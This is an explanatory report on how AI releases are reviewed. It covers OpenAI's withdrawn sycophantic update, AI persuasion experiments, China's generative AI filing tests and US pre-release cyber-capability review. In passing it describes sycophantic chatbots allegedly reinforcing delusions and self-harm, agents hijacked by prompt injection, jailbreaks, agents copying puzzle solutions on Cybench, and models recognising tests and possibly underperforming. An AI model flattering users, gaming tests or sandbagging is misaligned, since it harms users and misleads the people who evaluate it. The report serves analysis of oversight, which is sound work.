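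A safety case might have helped in April 2025. Its author would have had to write down a claim such as "this update does not encourage users' harmful plans" and list the evidence for it. OpenAI had no sycophancy test to cite, so the gap would have been obvious. But a safety case exposes such a gap only if its author thinks to include the claim, and in 2025 sycophancy was not on the list OpenAI gave its expert testers.

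It is less clear whether the three stages would catch a similar update today. Weeks of staff use should reveal more than a few sessions of expert testing, but OpenAI's staff use the model largely for work, while many of the public ask it for personal advice. Before staff use the new model, one check replays records from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Replaying old sessions is a good way to make a test resemble real use, but coding sessions will not show how the model talks to someone whose marriage is ending. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists "deployment simulation" among the company's methods. How useful that is for detecting flattery will depend on which conversations OpenAI simulates.

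OpenAI also still judges its own releases. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In April 2025, OpenAI's decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts and released the update anyway. An additional review helps most if the reviewers can stop a release that the rest of the company wants.

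### How much a conversation can change someone's mind

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, each told to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

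The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, from a month before the withdrawn update, shifted people's opinions by 11.8 points on average, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. The two versions are thought to be the same size and to differ only in their later training. A software inventory that listed both as "GPT-4o" would not distinguish them. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points, so an approver cannot judge persuasiveness by a model's size.

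A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. Giving the models personal information about the user added less than one point, but telling them to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Under that instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation.

The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. In one method, which resembles training on thumbs-up ratings, a second model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would change the user's mind, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. For a small model that anyone can download, this raised the persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024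 GPT-4o, so a buyer can't assume that only the largest companies can make a persuasive chatbot.

AI can now out-persuade experts as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the models shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

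The models' main advantage seems to have been the amount they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply and responded almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Limiting the length of replies might therefore reduce a chatbot's influence, but it would also make the chatbot less useful for explaining anything complicated.

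### A change of opinion is not yet a harm

These experiments are strong evidence that chatbots can change opinions, because the researchers assigned people at random and used control groups. They do not show that the change left people worse off. Someone who moves ten points towards a policy may have heard a good argument for it. The models were also instructed to persuade, and most people do not use them that way.

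One of the 2026 experiments measured behaviour as well as opinion. Models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. This shows that a conversation can affect what people do, but it is not evidence of harm, since the effect measured was donations to a children's charity.

Sycophancy also differs from persuasion in that the model supports the position people already hold instead of moving them towards one it has been given. A chatbot that agreed with everyone could score close to zero on a persuasion test and still leave people much too sure of themselves, so approvers need to test for both sycophancy and persuasion. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation among the risks the company assesses, but a test for manipulation might not detect a model that simply agrees.

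Controlled experiments can show what makes a model sycophantic. Hu and colleagues did this by varying how they selected training data, but they measured what the models wrote and not how it affected readers.

To measure harm, researchers would have to follow people after the conversation. They could randomly assign volunteers to a more or less agreeable version and ask a month later whether they had quit a job, ended a friendship or stopped a treatment, and whether they regretted it. But the most serious outcomes are too rare for a small study to detect, and exposing people to a version that researchers expected to endanger them would be unethical.

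### What eight states allege

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate state courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust. They say the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, helped people plan violent attacks and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

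The states are using consumer protection law, so they are also challenging what OpenAI told the public. They say the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). If the cases go to trial, OpenAI's release reviews could become important evidence. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

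OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards. It wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. Fortune notes that the incidents in the suits may all predate that version. The states answer that the current version is not clearly safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections don't work as intended.

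These are allegations, and a court would have to decide whether ChatGPT caused the injuries. Even if every conversation in the complaints is genuine, the states chose them because they were bad, so they don't show how often such conversations happen. Even a low rate could matter, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If one in a million had a dangerous conversation each week, that would be 500 people a week, yet an A/B test with 10,000 users would probably not include any of them.

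### When users prefer the answer an approver should reject

There is a reasonable case for giving users what they like. Most are adults who know more about their own lives than OpenAI does, and a company that overrules their preferences may be imposing its own taste. OpenAI also points out that ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

But a rating measures how an answer feels when the user reads it. Someone who asks whether to confront her boss can rate the encouragement immediately but learn only next week whether it was good advice. An answer may also harm other people, as when a chatbot assures a man that his sister is entirely to blame for their quarrel. Users' preferences were also inconsistent in this case. The trial group seemed to like the new model, but users complained soon after the general release.

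OpenAI's first response was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let them choose among several personalities. Letting users choose works well for tone, because a warm answer and a blunt one can contain the same advice. Measuring long-term satisfaction would catch advice that people come to regret, but it could miss the worst cases, since a person may be very satisfied with a chatbot that supports their delusion every day.

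An approver can deal with much of this by first testing for accuracy, dangerous advice and sycophancy, with limits set in advance, and then using users' ratings only to choose among the versions that pass. The company testing the meeting assistant may well find that managers prefer summaries that leave out their staff's objections. It should let managers choose the length and tone, but reject any version that drops the objections.

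## China's registration of generative AI: approval by question bank and pass rate

In China, a company needs the government's acceptance before it offers a chatbot to the public, and the authorities publish the minimum scores. For example, at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. OpenAI, by contrast, chooses its own release tests and sets its own pass marks. Outsiders can use the published Chinese figures to work out how much such a test proves, which they cannot do with an unpublished US threshold.

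### Who has to file, and with whom

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this includes most public chatbots and image generators. The measures would not apply to a company that built the meeting assistant only for its own staff.

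Providers apply through their local internet regulator, and the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), completes the filing. An app that only calls a model already on file can register with the local regulator alone. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025 (MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026)).

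*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous Bit Wise, draws on interviews held between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through registration. A company submits a report on its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial regulator login accounts to try the model before release. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes for several rounds.

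Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang describes it as registration, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that officials turned it into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view. The lawyers also told Bit Wise that the procedures kept changing, so a company filing today may face different ones. The CAC publishes successful filings but not unsuccessful ones, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

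### The tests and their pass marks

The 2023 measures contain no pass marks. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set them in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Some of the companies that take the tests helped draft the standard, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business.

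The current tests are as follows.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data, by hand** | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable | 160 of 4,000 |
| **Training data, by software** | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable | 2% of the sample |
| **Answers, by hand** | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable | 100 of 1,000 |
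| **Answers, by software** | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% acceptable | 100 of 1,000 |
| **Questions the model must refuse** | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| **Questions the model must not refuse** | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

Providers must also sample each data source before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use it.

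An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight concern "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as endangering their health. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful content, apply to services with stricter requirements, such as medical information. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the others. The provider must update it at least once a month.

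A model that passed the first refusal test by refusing everything would fail the second. The second test is useful because companies have an incentive to make a chatbot avoid any subject that might cause trouble. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes a press report that Baidu's Ernie chatbot was telling users to "try a different question". The standard requires the questions a model must not refuse to cover China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

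The second test counts only refusals, so a model can pass it with evasive or false answers. The standard sets no pass mark for accuracy in general. The assessor only checks that the provider has taken technical measures to improve it.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The pass marks in the table and the minimum sizes of the question banks are the same as in TC260's 2024 document, but several other requirements changed.

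- **Data samples.** The 4,000 items checked by hand used to come from the training data as a whole. Providers now need 4,000 of each type, so a model trained on text and images needs 8,000.
- **Software checks.** In 2024, keyword matching and classification models each needed their own sample of 1,000 answers. The standard combines them into one check.
- **Languages.** The question banks must now cover every language and type of output that the service supports. There is no minimum for each language, so a bank with 1,990 questions in Chinese and ten in English could arguably qualify.
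- **Suspending users.** Providers used to have to act after a user entered prohibited material three times in a row or five times in a day. They now choose and announce their own limit.
- **Additions.** Providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. There are also new rules for models that run on a user's device.
- **Removals.** The 2024 document required companies that built on another developer's model to use one that had been filed. It also told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help create biological or chemical weapons. Neither clause is in the standard.

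Removing the clause on deception and weapons did not make the assessment easier to pass, because the clause had no test attached. But the 31 risks do not include these dangers by name, and a provider can now meet the standard without checking for them.

### What a 90% pass mark allows

If exactly 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 90% ± 1.96√(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 88% to 92%. In the earlier FDA example, the lower end of the interval had to clear the limit. Under that rule, a model would need about 918 acceptable answers, rather than the 900 that China requires.

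A model whose true pass rate is 89% has about a 17% chance of passing when tested on a fresh sample of questions from a large bank. The standard does not limit the number of attempts, and with four independent attempts the model would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once.

A larger sample would reduce this error, but the bigger problem is that every failure counts equally. Suppose a bank has 2,000 questions, with the minimum 20 about endangering someone's health. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all ten would lose one percentage point. If ten risks had 20 questions each, a model could fail every question on all ten risks and still score about 90%.

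The test is likely to miss rare failures. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. If one did appear, it would count as one of the 100 failures allowed.

The 90% figure has a reasonable defence. The questions target known risks, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The pass mark also applies to the model's output before the provider filters it. Providers must screen what users type and employ people to monitor the service, so the test is only one of several protections.

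But these protections do not justify treating a fatal medical error like a mildly discriminatory remark. An approver could keep the overall pass mark and add a separate limit for each severe risk. For the worst risks, it could apply the 3/*n* rule and require at least 300 varied trials without a failure.

### Training a model to pass the test

Providers write their own question banks. To make models safer, the 2025 standard suggests building a bank of risky questions, using it to improve the model, and then testing the model again. This is a sensible way to train a model, but the standard doesn't require providers to keep those questions out of the final assessment. The FDA, by contrast, tells device makers to separate training data from test data.

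Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to only 70% of new questions about the listed risks. If its developer trains it on four-fifths of the question bank until it answers all of those questions acceptably, its score on the whole bank will be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70% = 94%, which is comfortably enough to pass.

Firms have often prepared far more questions than the published minimum. In July 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the regulator wanted 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse, about half of them political (Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*). A bigger bank tests more cases, but it doesn't prevent a company from training its model on the questions.

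Specialised agencies now help AI companies pass the registration test, according to Woo (2025), *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule*, and related coverage of the same *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Some of this work may make models safer, but an agency paid to get models through the test has little reason to look for failures the test would miss.

The regulator's own testing is a better safeguard because a company cannot train on questions it has never seen. That advantage probably shrinks with each round, as the company learns which answers officials reject. A regulator could preserve it by using new questions every time.

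### Political control is part of what China approves

The first group of risks includes inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and undermining national unity. ChinaTalk's explainer *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* calls political censorship the "bottom line" of the standard. An accurate answer about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre could therefore fail, while one that repeated the official position would pass.

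The results are visible in finished products. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test that put questions in simplified Chinese to three Chinese chatbots, using accounts set to New York. All three kept closely to the government's positions on China's political system and territorial claims. A foreign buyer shouldn't read a Chinese filing as a general safety certificate, because the score combines protection from harm with obedience to the Communist Party.

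The testing method does not depend on these values. A hospital could replace the 31 risks with its own, such as wrong doses and missed emergencies. It could then sample answers, set pass marks, and test whether a chatbot answers questions it should refuse or refuses questions it should answer. The paired refusal tests would be particularly useful, because a medical chatbot that refuses to discuss overdoses can also do harm. The statistical weaknesses would remain, because they would be the same for any list of risks.

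Some of the categories would make poor test criteria under any political system, because two graders could easily disagree about whether an answer belongs in them. One covers all "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", and another covers "other types of discriminatory content". The standard calls for providers to write down how to identify each risk, but doesn't require them to measure how often their graders agree.

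### How far the tests answer the four questions

The tests on **learning** mainly detect openly objectionable data. In the earlier example of 260 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, a 10% sample would include about 25 poisoned ones. Even if the software flagged all 25, they would be about one in a million of the documents checked, far below the 2% allowed. Number lists that carry a hidden preference would also pass. The new backdoor inspections address the right problem, but the assessor checks only that the provider has a method and keeps records of using it.

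On **inference**, the question bank must include at least 20 questions about privacy and 20 about personal information. These might reveal a chatbot that discloses a private address, but no test gives the model a set of permitted records and checks what it infers from them. The assessment therefore would not show whether an assistant with access to someone's calendar would conclude that the person is ill.

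The rules on **retention** deal mostly with consent. Providers need permission to train on personal information, and users must be able to stop the service from training on what they type. The suggested maximum for reaching that setting is four clicks. The assessor checks that the setting works, but no test measures how much training text a model has memorised.

The tests assess **influence** only by checking what a model says. They can detect an answer that incites violence, but they do not measure how far a conversation changes someone's opinions or whether the model flatters users. Providers must monitor inputs for injection attacks, but no pass mark covers an agent's use of tools.

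### What researchers say the process achieves

Outside researchers told Woo that Chinese chatbots are safer than American ones by some measures, because they produce less violent and pornographic content and are less likely to steer people towards self-harm. This fits what the tests measure, but the tests may not be the cause, since Chinese developers also train their models on an internet that the government has already censored.

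Sheehan added that Chinese models can be easier to "jailbreak", or trick past their safeguards, in English. A question bank written mostly in Chinese could leave such a gap, which may be a reason for the new language requirement.

When American researchers downloaded Chinese models and ran them on their own computers, much of the censorship disappeared, so some of it comes from software around the model and not from the weights. An approver can therefore learn little from a chatbot's filing about how the same model behaves without its filters.

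Chinese testers have found weaknesses too. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These tests covered coding, which the filing process hardly addresses, so a model could pass one and do badly in the other. CAICT also reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to induce such output.

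In another test, CAICT and Ant Group found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 produced before its final answers. A test that grades only the final answers would miss this content.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft both the 2024 document and the standard, has said that China's rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. They depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reporting to the government. The filing process therefore gives officials a good deal of evidence about prohibited content but much less about dangerous capabilities.

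### Updates, enforcement and new rules in 2026

Providers must repeat their own safety assessment after "important" updates, but that word is as vague in the standard as "significant" is in the Pentagon's process. The regulator does record some changes made after filing. In November 2026, Apple Intelligence completed a filing that added tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

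China still has no single AI law. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that in 2026 the government introduced or implemented rules on agents, companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, and shifted its focus from writing rules to supervising products. The measures on human-like companion services took effect in July. That month the state planning agency said it would speed up work on an AI law (Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026)).

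The 133 services that completed national filing in September and October 2026 included one companion service and three that run on phones.

Merits & Tree reports that by July, the first phase of a government enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content. Most of those products had probably never filed or registered, since only about 2,200 services and apps had done so by the end of October.

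## US review of frontier models before release: a secret threshold for capability

The US government has set a classified threshold for how good an AI model is at breaking into computers. A model that reaches it faces more scrutiny. The threshold is meant for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. China, by contrast, publishes the scores that a chatbot must reach.

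### From voluntary testing to a presidential order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the office at NIST that tests commercial AI models for the federal government. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails.

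The main cause was Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the model could "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic limited the release. Such a model could help a bank find the holes in its own software, or help a thief find them before the bank does.

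In May, President Trump turned down a draft order that would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On June 2, the president signed a version that allows up to 30 days, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

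### How the order works

The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up the following process.

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
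3. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long partners have the model before everyone else does. During that time, partners can look for and repair flaws in their own systems. The order also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate finding vulnerabilities and distributing patches, and names rural hospitals and community banks among the organisations that need better tools.

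Developers take part voluntarily. The relevant section of the order states that it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

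That denial limits only what one section of the order authorises, and does not affect powers the government holds under other laws.

### Testing what a model lets people do

A vulnerability scan looks for ways to attack a program, while a capability test looks for ways someone could use the program to harm others. For most software the scan matters far more, because a payroll system with no security holes is of little use to an attacker. But a model with a secure login page, encrypted storage and properly signed weights could still write code that breaks into a hospital's computer systems.

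A model that resists hijacking can still be good at hacking. CAISI assessed the two separately in its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Publicly available prompt injection attacks never succeeded in hijacking GLM-5.2, but it was also the most capable downloadable model at hacking in June 2026. A buyer who tested only its defences would have missed how much it could help an attacker.

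CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, combined both kinds of evidence in one report. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some that it had built with universities and federal agencies.

| What CAISI tested | Result | What it tells an approver |
|---|---|---|
| **Hacking and software engineering** | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model | What a user could do with the model |
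| **Hijacking** | Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow malicious instructions | What an attacker could do to the model's user |
| **Jailbreaking** | With a common technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models | Whether refusals can be relied on |
| **Political content** | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives | What readers may come to believe |

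The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulated environment. The 8% result shows that other developers had largely stopped their models from answering such requests when the same technique was used. Without that comparison, the 94% might suggest that nobody knows how to do this.

The choice of what to compare was partly political. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to be careful with his claim, but less of a reason to doubt the figures, since CAISI named the models and described the tasks.

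### A closer look at hacking ability

A newer evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives a better idea of what the classified benchmark might contain. It reports the results of tests that CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, ran in July 2026 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

In one test, Kimi K3 had to build a working attack from each of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attack has several stages, starting with reaching the faulty code and making it crash, and ending with arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the best models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

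The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 computers. An attacker who already has a foothold needs 32 steps to complete the attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

That single success matters more than the average, because an attacker who can make ten attempts at a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate could be much higher or lower than 10%, since ten attempts are too few to estimate it precisely.

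As in a penetration test, a failure proves much less than a success. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 41 tries is still consistent with a success rate as high as about 7% on similar tasks. The testers also limited the model to 100 million tokens per attempt on the network, and a patient attacker might use more or write better instructions.

Other features of the test also exaggerate the danger. The network had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way through the network. The testers therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access.

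### Putting models on one scale

A threshold needs some way to combine results from tasks of very different difficulty. In its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty should solve it half the time. CAISI then scales the scores so that each additional 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

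GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 has a 10% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 9, and the formula gives GPT-5.5 a chance of about 61%. A difference that looks modest on easy tasks can therefore be very large on the hard tasks that a threshold for dangerous ability concerns.

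These scores give equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The order's threshold concerns hacking alone. An overall score would be a poor substitute, because a model could be unusually good at hacking and mediocre at everything else.

No statistical method can determine where the threshold should be. If the agencies set it at completing the simulated attack once, it would already cover at least four commercial models as well as Kimi K3. If they set it much higher, it might miss a model that gives ordinary criminals abilities they previously lacked.

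The right threshold also changes as other developers catch up. CAISI estimated in May that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the American frontier, and DeepSeek and Moonshot let people download their models. An ability that the review holds back for a month or two will probably be available to anyone within a year or so. The review is therefore more useful for giving defenders a head start than for preventing an ability from spreading.

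### Why testers want the safeguards off

Developers often provide CAISI with versions of their models that have safeguards reduced or removed. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the testers switched off the safeguards around the American models so that refusals would not hide what the models could do.

Suppose one model can solve 70% of hacking tasks but refuses 92% of requests for help with them. A tester of the public version would record a success rate of about 6%. A weaker model that can solve 30% of the tasks and refuses only 6% of requests would score about 28% and look far more dangerous. It is more dangerous when a criminal simply types a request, but if someone bypasses the stronger model's refusals or steals its weights, that model's success rate rises to 70%.

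An approver needs both measurements and some evidence of how hard the safeguards are to defeat, such as DeepSeek's 94% in the jailbreaking test. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its measured ability was close to what any user would get.

Testing a model without safeguards is itself risky, as the Claude break-ins during cybersecurity tests showed. The test environment has to contain any behavior that the safeguards would normally prevent.

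Testers also have to check how a model got its answers, because it can score well without doing the hacking itself. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from past competitions, CAISI found that agents had searched the web for other people's solutions and copied the secret string that proves a puzzle has been solved.

A model might also do worse on purpose if it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where guessing would score 0.5. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and newer models may differ. Still, an approver should treat a low capability score as weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, especially if its reasoning mentions being tested.

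### A finished framework that the public cannot read

On August 3, 2026, a White House official confirmed that the framework for the voluntary review was finished but gave no details of its contents, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

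The next day, officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Only companies that take part may see the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, so the public knows its scope only from the order, which covers hacking ability but does not specify how much a model must have to be covered. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists unanswered questions about the framework, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the British institute that helped test Kimi K3.

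That same month, the White House and several leading companies released a separate document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation and a positive step in many ways, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

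### Is the review a licence in practice?

Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. The controls forced the models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

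OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with the government. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. A company that had seen what happened to Anthropic, which was also fighting its designation as a supply-chain risk, would find it hard to treat a request as optional. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

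The order itself sets no penalty for developers that don't take part. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that these developers may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. In June, the lawyers still considered the American approach light compared with the EU's AI Act, which is binding and carries large fines.

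The case for calling the review licensing is strong but not conclusive for June and July 2026, when one company lost public access to its models and another waited for clearance. OpenAI agreed to the request, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Both episodes also came before the framework was finished, and a settled procedure might be more predictable. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

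An informal system can be worse for a developer than a formal one. A company denied a licence can usually ask for reasons and go to court, but one that gives in to an informal request has no decision to challenge. Under the 2026 defence act, a contractor waiting for an authority to operate can appeal, but the June order gives frontier developers no comparable right. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

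### How much needs to be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Once a benchmark is public, its answers spread online and into training data, as the Cybench searches show. A developer who knew the exact tasks and threshold could also train a model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its dangerous ability. Publishing detailed attack problems might also help the people the government is worried about.

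DeepSeek V4 did about as well as the latest American models on benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen, but on CAISI's own selection, which included private tests, it performed like a model eight months older. It scored 74% on a public programming benchmark and 44% on a private one. GPT-5.4 mini fell from 73% to 41% on the same two tests, so the private one may simply be harder, and DeepSeek V4's drop does not prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions.

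None of these reasons applies to the rules of the process. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish how long a review takes, who qualifies as a trusted partner and how a developer can dispute a result. The order classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the framework for working with developers to be secret. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* says that most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so the people building the models may not know how the government judges those models.

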